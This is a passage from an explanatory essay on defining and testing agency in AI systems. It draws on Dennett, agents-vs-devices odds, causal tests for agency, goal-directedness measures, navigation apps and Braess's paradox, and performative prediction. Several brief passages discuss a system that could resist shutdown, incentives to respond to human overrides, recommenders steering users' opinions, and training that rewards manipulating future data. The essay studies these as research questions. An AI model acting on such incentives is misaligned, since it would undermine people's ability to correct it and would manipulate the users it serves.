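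So the existence of a utility function cannot make something an agent. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* discusses a robot programmed to find anything that looks blue and shoot it with a laser. An observer might say that the robot wants to minimise the amount of blue, then add exceptions wherever this fails, such as one for holograms. The essay compares this to overfitting, where a curve is bent through every data point until it is useless for predicting new ones. It concludes that the robot is not minimising anything and merely follows its program. But a chess engine also merely follows its program, and "wants to win" is still an excellent description of it. "Wants to minimise blue" is a poor description because it needs so many exceptions.

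### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by what it optimises. Any system can be described in both ways, so they ask which description makes its behaviour more probable. Let *D* be the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, and *G* the same average over all the agents, with each device or agent weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, then

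*P*(agent given the behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Suppose, for example, that a walker in a field can step north, south, east or west. One lamp stands due east of the walker, and 99 others to the west. A random device takes each direction with probability 0.25. An agent that wants a particular lamp steps towards it with probability 0.9. We see the walker take five steps east.

- The random device does this with probability 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.00098.
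- An agent that wants the eastern lamp does it with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59.

The second number is about 605 times the first. But we chose the eastern lamp only after seeing the steps. Beforehand, an agent could have wanted any of the 100 lamps, so this goal gets a weight of 1 in 100, and the odds in favour of an agent drop to about 6 to 1. The other 99 goals add almost nothing, because each would have taken the walker the other way. After three steps the odds still favoured the device by about 2 to 1, and with 1,000 lamps they would slightly favour it even after five.

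The weighting also deals with utility functions made to fit the observed behavior. Suppose we say that the walker wanted to take exactly these five steps. An agent with that goal might take them with probability 1. But there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences of five steps, and one such goal for each. Giving each goal a weight of 1 in 1,024 lowers the probability to 0.00098, the same as for the random device.

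A less random device causes more difficulty. A device that steps east with probability 0.9, whatever is in the field, explains the five steps as well as the lamp-seeking agent does. It is also favoured by 25 to 1, because there are only four such devices, one for each direction, and 100 lamps. More steps east would not help, since both descriptions predict them equally well, but we can move the lamp due north of the walker. The agent should now step north with probability 0.9, while the device does so with probability of only about 0.033, if it chooses equally among the other three directions when it does not go east. Five steps north would favour the agent by 27<sup>5</sup>, or about 14 million to 1, and five more steps east would favour the device by just as much. This is a test by intervention, and some researchers base their whole definition of agency on such tests.

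Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to what was in front of them and the direction of their last move, which gave 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion possible rules. Their agents each headed for one balloon and sometimes made mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

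| What the system did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Changed balloons on the way, if agents can switch goals | Agent | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
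| The same path, if agents cannot switch goals | Device | A trillion to 1 |

The method's results mostly match common sense, and it detects a goal even when the system pursues it clumsily. But the last two rows describe the same path, and the answer reverses when the observer allows for a change of goal. The result for walls also depends on the observer's list of possible goals. The list contained only balloons, so the method could not have concluded that the system wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability that takes account of the observer's biases and background knowledge.

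They also discuss some familiar systems without calculating anything. A falling stone is a device, because "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent. Another example is AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "wants to win at Go" is very short. By this criterion, the network counts as an agent even if it only reacts to the board and does no planning.

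A* seems to belong near the thermostat, because a few lines of code describe it about as briefly as a statement of its goal does. A mechanical description of a language model would be as unwieldy as one of AlphaGo's network, but it is much harder to think of a short goal that predicts what the model will write.

The method becomes less clear-cut if we allow every possible program as a device. Suppose each program gets a weight of 2<sup>−length in bits</sup>, as theories do in Bengio and colleagues' design for Scientist AI. One of these programs contains a general planner, and adding a goal to it gives a device that behaves exactly like an agent. The agent description's advantage over the device descriptions can then never exceed the number of bits needed to write out the planner, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length.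 But this scheme doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so everything might start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on goals, for example counting each bit of a goal's description twice. This may be a sensible correction, but the observer has to decide how large it should be.

### Deciding what the system is

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices made beforehand. They take four conditions for agency largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each one requires such a choice. In their view, even whether the walker is one thing depends on the observer.

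An agent must first be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, we can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around only its last few layers, which makes the earlier layers part of the environment. Moving the boundary can change some important quantities, including which policy is best.

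An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird meets this condition when it flaps its wings, but a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Researchers can analyse this with a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which, but whether they find an agent can depend on which variables they include.

To be an agent, a system must also have a goal. Abel and colleagues give an even simpler version of the triviality problem, a reward function that is zero for everything. Every action is then equally good, so every system is doing as well as it can. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to rule out these goals.

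Finally, it must adapt. A thermostat adapts if turning on the heating when the room gets cold counts as adapting, but not if only changes in its rule count, because it follows the same rule all year.

Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that someone has to choose, but they also call the choices arbitrary. That is a stronger claim, because we may have to choose where to draw a boundary and still have good reasons for drawing it in one place rather than another.

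The navigation app shows how much can depend on the boundary.

| Boundary | What it produces | A goal that fits | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app | A route on a screen | The lowest predicted travel time | Finds a new route after a missed turn |
| The app and its driver | The movements of a car | Reaching the driver's destination | Avoids jams that the app knows about and potholes that the driver sees |
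| The company that develops the app | New versions of the app | Keeping its users, perhaps | Changes the app when users complain |

Karnofsky's tool is the system in the first row. Almost everyone would call the system in the second row an agent, since it includes a person. People who disagree about whether "the system" chose the route may simply be thinking of different rows.

For a language model, the widest boundary includes the training process as well as the company. Suppose a chatbot's network stays the same between releases. Each version then follows a fixed policy, which users' praise or complaints cannot change. But the company collects users' ratings and trains the next version on them. Together, the company and its training process form a closed loop that might take months to complete. If users rate flattery more highly, the chatbot may become more flattering with each release,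 even though no version changes itself. A tester who examines a single version could measure how much it flatters people but would not see where the trend comes from.

### Why some frames are better than others

Even if agency depends on a frame, some frames may be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame. A train passenger can be still relative to the carriage while moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the ground. Speed isn't a matter of opinion, though, because physics has exact rules for converting between the two measurements. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency, so the comparison is imperfect. They do suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which is close to Dennett's earlier proposal.

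Dennett wrote that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but that the stance's success or failure is perfectly objective. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We can correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and made up its beliefs and desires to match. The same answer applies to the rock and to the faulty route-finder.

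We can also test an agent's boundaries this way. If we treat the app and its driver as one agent heading to the airport, we can predict that the car will get there even if a road is closed, without knowing which of them will detect the closure first. Grouping the app with a windscreen wiper adds no predictions beyond those we could make from each separately.

Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a well-known objection to relying on prediction. Suppose that Martians could predict everything we do by calculating the motion of every particle. They wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. We would then seem to be agents only to observers with limited intelligence.

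Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

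He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human observer. A woman answers the phone and asks her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including a near-collision at a junction five miles away. Without the idea that people have beliefs and desires, the Martian would find the human's success miraculous.

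This reply also works for machines. An engineer who understands every line of a chess engine's code can still predict that it will beat a beginner, whatever the beginner plays. That prediction depends on what the engine's moves have in common across all those games. Understanding how a system works is therefore no reason to stop calling it an agent.

Prediction will not always pick out a single description. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person may work about equally well, and that there may then be no further fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly ever matters for people, because we are connected to the world in so many ways that few interpretations fit all of our behaviour. A thermostat has so few connections that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If designers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography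 and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit fewer and fewer other roles. He sees no "magic moment" at which the thermostat acquires a real representation of the world. Language models have absorbed a great deal about the world from text, but the same model can argue for either side of a question or pursue almost any task a user sets, so many different goals may fit it about equally well.

Even when a description works in some situations, it may fail in others. "Wants to win" predicts a chess engine's moves extremely well, but it would be wrong to predict from this that the engine would drug its opponent. The east-walking device looked just like a lamp-seeker until the lamp moved. Anyone who argues that a future system will resist being switched off because it is an agent needs evidence that its apparent goal also predicts its behaviour in situations of that kind.

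## The view that agency is a causal property that can be tested

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on experiments like moving the walker's lamp. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. They object to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices partly because that method is based only on what a system actually does, and so could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

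### Finding an agent by experiment

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A graph of a ball that someone rolls across the ice would look much the same.

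To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism* for each variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time. Its policy therefore depends on both of the other mechanisms.

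The mouse needs a chance to learn of the change, which the experimenter can provide by repeating the game under the new conditions until the mouse's behaviour settles. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would show nothing, because the mouse would go the usual way.

In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the variables and their mechanisms, and decide how to measure and change each one.
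2. Change one of them while holding all the others fixed, and draw an arrow to anything that responds. Do this for every pair.
3. When one mechanism responds to another, check whether it still responds if the variable behind the other no longer affects anything else. The mouse would ignore changes in the ice if its position had no effect on getting cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means. It would still respond to the cheese.
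4. Check whether the response stops when the system's own output no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choice did not move it, it would have no reason to adapt.
5. If a response passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the other one a goal. Decisions and goals that these responses connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. Two are very demanding. Every agent has to choose the best available action in every situation, and the experimenter has to be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also give false positives. Nobody could rearrange a city's traffic that freely, so outside simulations the procedure is most useful for thought experiments.

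### Drivers who ignore the route

Suppose two programs choose routes on the four-place map, where the route through A is 9 miles and the route through B is 7, but roadworks sometimes add 3 miles beyond B. One program is A*, which always has the current road lengths. The other is a router that developers keep retraining by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a trip arrives on time. Suppose also that shorter trips are more often on time.

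| What happens on the roads | A* displays | The retrained router learns to display |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers follow the display | B | B |
| Drivers follow the display, and there are roadworks beyond B | A | A |
| Drivers ignore the display | B | Either |
| Drivers ignore the display, and there are roadworks beyond B | A | Either |
| Drivers always take the route that is not on display | B | A |

As long as drivers follow the display, the two programs look the same. When displayed routes no longer influence where people drive, A* displays the same routes as before. It still switches to A when the roadworks begin, because it calculates only from road lengths, not from what drivers do with its answer. It therefore fails the check in step 4. One could also say that A* never changes its policy and only receives a new map, but then it fails at step 2.

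The router passes the test because its earlier response to roadworks depended on its output having an effect. When drivers ignore it, it gets the same reward whichever route it displays, so training does not teach it to prefer one route or to respond to roadworks.

In practice, the contrary drivers in the last row would provide a better test. If drivers merely ignore the display, a router that has already learned to show B is under no pressure to continue or stop. With contrary drivers, displaying B sends everyone on the 9-mile route. A* keeps displaying B forever, while the router learns to display A.

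This supports Karnofsky's claim that nothing in a program like Google Maps directs it to bring about a result in the world. But it does not support defining agency by whether a program carries out its own plans, since people do all the driving in both cases and only one of the programs passes the test.

### Whether to include the process that made the system

If the developers stop training the router and release the finished network, its policy is fixed, and drivers who go against its directions will no longer change it. The router therefore passes the test for agency only when its training process is included. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process and the policy together as an agent, but generally not the learned policy alone.

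On this view, a thermostat passes the test for agency if we include its design. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat.

If a system includes the people who make it, A* passes too, because its engineers would rewrite it if they noticed the contrary drivers. So does a bottle cap, if we include its manufacturer. We would expect any system containing engineers to adapt, so we learn little about what they made. Training is a more informative case because it adjusts a system automatically, sometimes to things its developers never considered.

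Kenton and colleagues show how this can happen with a system that recommends content. Some researchers worry that such systems push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers built the model from past data, its predictions may depend on how recommendations change people's opinions. If those opinions shifted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though its reward does not include their actual behaviour.

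The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the goal if we leave out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and goals depend on the frame, meaning the choice of variables, and Abel and colleagues later argued that agency in general is frame-dependent. Once someone has chosen the variables, however, experiments determine which are decisions and which are goals.

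The procedure can also merge agents. When a person and a robot share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake to fix in later work. The procedure might also merge a driver and a retrained router if both were working towards an early arrival.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the procedure gives only a yes or no and requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. They instead propose a numerical measure of how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They take the idea from Dennett and apply it to a causal graph.

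Suppose a system observes *s* and takes one of *k* possible actions, *d*. Its goal-directedness is

the maximum over *q* of the average of [log *q*(*d* given *s*) − log(1/*k*)]

with the terms added up if the system makes several decisions. The average is over what the system actually does. Each *q* is a model of an agent with the goal in question. For every level of success at the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

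In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, with equal chances of each, and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess between two actions scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two actions.

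A mouse that always runs right scores zero, because it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score the maximum of 0.69. The score is therefore only as informative as the range of situations used to calculate it.

Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not change the score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither behavior is likely by chance. The maximum score also rises with the number of options, so a higher score need not mean more agency. The same was true of selection measured in bits.

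MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. If drivers ignore the display, neither A* nor the router is directed at short trips, which fits the navigation test. But when drivers follow the display, A* gets the maximum score for short trips, although it fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. The measure depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations we include, while the test depends on what would happen if the program's output had different effects. If the goal is only that the *displayed* route should be short, A* gets the maximum score even if nobody looks at the screen.

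### Searching, steering, recovering and learning

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks people use the word "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes *selection* as trying out options, scoring them, and keeping the best. Only the final choice matters, so trying bad options does no harm. *Control* means steering through a situation with no chance to go back. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets only one path, and every turn affects which turns are available later.

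A* performs selection when it plans a route, so its success depends on its model. If a bridge is out, it may choose the best route on the map and still send the driver to a river. Success at control depends on what happens in the world. A chess engine does both, since it controls a game by selecting among moves. Demski orders some examples from a bottle cap through a thermostat, a plant and a guided missile to a chess program. He thinks a controller with search inside it is clearly agent-like, but that things become agent-like somewhere before that point. He does not offer a precise definition and says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

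Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if disturbed along the way. The system includes whatever is being changed. Builders and their construction site together count as one, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still converges to the same answer. A* is more fragile. Suppose someone changes the recorded distance to B on the four-place map from 4 miles to 9 just after the first step. With the original estimates, B now scores 12 and A scores 8. The program expands A, finds the 9-mile route and stops without correcting the false distance. The driver and the navigation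 app together recover much better, because the app reroutes after a wrong turn.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimizing system by this definition, so passing Flint's test is not enough for agency. He accepts this and treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. Another property he describes, *retargetability*, is closer to what people usually mean by agency. A small change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase somewhere else, but no equally small change will make the ball roll to a different place. Typing a new destination into a navigation app redirects the car and driver just as easily.

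In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, at least in a minimal sense, while systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with the right answers attached, are not. Both kinds learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which would be enough for agency by the criteria of the philosopher Fred Dretske. But reinforcement learning also responds to the consequences of outputs. It can strengthen an output that earns no reward now because that output leads to a situation in which the system can do well later. Butlin argues that supervised learning only improves the response to each input separately.

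None of these works classifies all six systems described at the start, but their criteria suggest the following answers.

| System | Adapts if its outputs have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Selection or control (Demski) | Returns to its target after a disturbance (Flint) | Learned from the results of its outputs (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* on a map | No, unless we include its engineers | Selection | Not if someone corrupts its records | No |
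| Navigation app | No, unless developers retrain it on actual trips | Selection; control together with the driver | Yes, together with the driver | No, if it only learned to predict travel times |
| Chess engine | No, unless we include its programmers | Both | Yes, on the board | No if programmers wrote it by hand; yes for AlphaZero |
| Watson on *Jeopardy!* | No, unless we include its training and engineers | Both: it selects answers and steers a game | Partly: it changes its strategy after a mistake | Mostly no for answering; close to yes for betting |
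| Language model answering questions | Perhaps, if the question describes the change | Control as it writes; some selection in its reasoning | Sometimes, if it notices an error in its reasoning | Yes in a weak sense after reinforcement learning, since early words affect later ones |
| Language model in a loop | Often, if it can read about the change | Control, with some selection | Often, within its permissions | Yes, if its training rewarded long tasks |

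### What a capable agent has to know

The tests so far examine how a system behaves or learns. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead prove that the policy of any system that can reach a wide range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed the system to have one.

The agent in their proof receives a goal and the history so far, and it outputs an action. Goals can be sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Let *δ* (delta) be the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, and let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out an estimate of *P* that is wrong by at most

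√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

If *P* is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with up to 101 steps and 0.024 for goals with up to 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, we might ask it to make a certain turn 100 times and let it aim for either more than 60 successes or at most 60. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If we repeat this with 61, 62 and so on, we can estimate how often the turn succeeds from the number at which the agent switches goals.

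The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment in which the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must have at least two actions, and its policy must not be random. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about failure rates. The researchers could still recover a good model from these agents, and its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. They left partly observable environments as an open problem, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up.

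In the theorem, the goals come from outside the system, as a destination does in a navigation app, so the result does not show that capable systems have goals of their own. It shows that the information in a world model is present in a system's policy, but not that the system uses it to plan. Having a world model does not imply having goals either, and Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to have a world model without goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

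Reaching many goals in a fixed environment is also different from adapting when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result about agents that can adapt to many such changes. Those agents need knowledge of cause and effect that an agent pursuing many goals in a fixed environment can do without. So a system could reach destinations well enough to meet the theorem's conditions and still fail the navigation test.

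### A chess engine that nobody retrains

A chess engine can search many moves ahead even if its code never changes. Demski would call such an engine agent-like because it controls a game through search. It passes Flint's test within the game. It also seems to meet the criterion in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), which holds that an agent's essential property is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. Butlin's argument gives no reason to call the engine an agent, because it never learned from the results of its moves.

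The test of Kenton and colleagues, which requires that a system be able to learn of a change, is harder to apply. Suppose tournament organisers change how knights move. The engine keeps planning with the old rule and loses, but this doesn't settle whether it fails the test, because nobody has told it of the change. We could tell a human player in one sentence, but a programmer would have to edit the engine's rules, and it is unclear whether this informs the engine or replaces it with a different one.

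Another program runs the same search but reads the rules of the game from a file, so it can play a new game without retraining if given a new file. Where the rules are stored has practical consequences, though it seems an odd reason to call one program an agent and the other not. The second program can adapt to anything someone writes in the file, while a programmer has to change the first for each new game.

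Language models make this problem more pressing. A model's network may be as fixed as the engine's code, yet if it reads in its instructions that the "archive" function now deletes files, it will probably stop using that function to store them. Kenton and colleagues were right in 2022 that most fixed policies could not respond to such a change, but a model that can read about the change often can, so the end of its training does not show that it fails the test. To show that it passes, a tester would also have to check that it stops adapting when its outputs have no effect.

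How quickly a system adapts matters as much as whether it adapts. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a person can override. The best policy for such a system generally depends on how the overriding works, so a system that can adapt has an incentive to respond to the overrides. A fixed route-finder will never respond. A router that developers retrain every night might respond by the next morning, and a language model in a loop might respond within the same task, before anyone has read its output.

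## Does a human who carries out the plan make the system less of an agent?

Imagine two cars with the same navigation program. In one, a driver follows every instruction, and in the other, the program controls the steering. Both cars take the same roads and arrive at the same time.

Karnofsky would call the program a tool in the first car and an agent in the second. Yudkowsky would see little difference unless the driver can recognise a bad route. Most of those who think agency comes in degrees would rate the program in the first car lower for its effect on the world, but they disagree about how much lower. Anyone who takes Dennett's approach can treat the whole car, including any driver, as one system, and will then find an agent in both cases. Kenton and colleagues' test gives the program the same result in both cars, because it does not depend on who steers.

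How much the driver matters also depends on what the driver does. Some drivers choose the route, such as the coast road instead of the two faster routes on the screen. Some check the plan, and turn back at a flooded bridge that the map shows as open. Others only follow instructions, turning left when told to. Karnofsky wanted his tool to display alternatives and predicted results so that people could choose a plan and check it.

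### When thousands of drivers follow one app

Drivers with a navigation app can usually do both, so navigation is a good case for finding out how much that restrains a system. Most of the research uses traffic models. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) models drivers with an app, who take the quickest route, and drivers without one, who know little about side streets and prefer main roads. It then varies the share of drivers with an app. The paper states that its conclusions apply both to people who follow an app's directions and to driverless cars that follow a shortest-path algorithm. The model treats the two alike because it assumes that people do what the app suggests.

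In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017) applied the model to the road map of Los Angeles. As more drivers used an app, the total distance driven fell. But a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) reports a sharp rise in the share of drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads, many of them residential. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* found that heavy use of navigation services concentrates cars on fewer roads, typically highways and major through roads. The two results differ on which roads gain traffic, perhaps because the models are based on different assumptions about how people drive without an app. In both, the app changes traffic across a whole city, although its objective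 covers only one trip at a time.

The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains why routes that are best for each driver do not minimise congestion. Every car on a busy road delays the others. This delay is an *externality*, a cost that one person's decision imposes on people who had no say in it.

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that, for this reason, a new road can slow everyone down. Take the four-place map again, but give the roads travel times instead of lengths, and let 4,000 drivers go from S to G. The roads from S to B and from A to G are wide and always take 45 minutes. The roads from S to A and from B to G are narrow, and each takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100. With 2,000 cars on each route, every trip takes

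2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

The city now opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to use it needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, and others follow. Even if all 4,000 cars crowd onto the narrow road to A, it takes 40 minutes, so going to B by way of A always beats the 45-minute road. The same reasoning applies from A to G. Everyone therefore ends up on the route through both A and B, which takes

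4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

A driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 85 minutes, so nobody does. Together the drivers lose 1,000 hours.

Drivers could get into this situation by trial and error, but an app can get them there faster. Suppose that only drivers with the app know about the link, and that the rest split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
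|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 400 | 44 | 67 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

With 400 users, the app does a little good, because the time they save outweighs the 2 minutes they add to everyone else's drive. As the number of users grows beyond that, the app does more and more harm, but its advice remains correct for each driver, and everyone without the app still has a reason to install it.

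All 4,000 drivers could check the route and be free to refuse it, and the trip would still take 80 minutes. The route is the fastest one open to them, and anyone who wants to arrive early will choose the link. Gwern describes drivers in this position as "appendages" of the tool. That is a fair description of the traffic, but the app has no objective concerning traffic, so its calculation neither favours nor avoids the 80-minute result.

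Developers can give an app such an objective. Google Research describes an experiment on real streets in which researchers picked roughly 100 road segments in each city based on past congestion. On treatment days, the modified routing steered all trips that would have used these segments when congested towards alternatives with similar travel times. This changed the recommendation for under 2 percent of observed trips. Drivers had the same job as on other days, and only the app's ranking of routes changed.

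It probably matters that the alternatives took about as long. On Braess's map, the lowest possible average is just under 65 minutes, with 500 cars using the link and 1,750 on each of the old routes. But those 500 would need only 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, so the slower drivers would have a good reason to ignore the app. Driverless cars would stay on the routes the program gave them. The drivers' freedom to choose does take control away from the system here, and if they all choose the link, every trip takes 80 minutes.

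### When a forecast scores better by changing the world

If an app warns of a traffic jam, drivers go elsewhere and the jam may never form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. They give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and so makes a default more likely. Yudkowsky's example of an oracle that drives a patient to suicide by forecasting the patient's death is an extreme case.

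Perdomo and colleagues measure such a model by its *performative risk*, its average error on the data that result from using it. A model is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. These can come apart, as they demonstrate with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To put numbers on their example, let *f* be the forecast probability of heads and let the true probability be

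*p* = 0.7 + 0.2 × (*f* − 0.5)

If the developers start with a forecast of 0.70, the coin comes up heads 74 percent of the time. They retrain the model to forecast 0.74, and the frequency rises to 74.8 percent. Further retraining brings both numbers to 0.75, which is the stable forecast. But a forecast of 0.83 has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though the coin then comes up heads only 77 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

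Ordinary retraining does not find the exaggerated forecast, because it takes each batch of data as given and never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data do not change too much in response to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and presents methods that search for the optimal one directly. These methods make sense for a decision-maker whose loss measures the real consequences of its decisions, but if the loss measures only forecasting error, they reward a system for making people more predictable.

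Developers might also do this by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that could score better by changing their own future data. They call this incentive *hidden* if the training method does not lead a system to act on it. In one test, a system plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. They trained the system only on the reward for the current round, so it should have learned to defect, and with their basic training method it did.

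They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best, and randomly varies their learning settings. Large populations then often learned to cooperate. Each learner still trained on the current reward alone, but those that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher scores when the worst were replaced. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, failed the test without any such selection in three of five runs, in which it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

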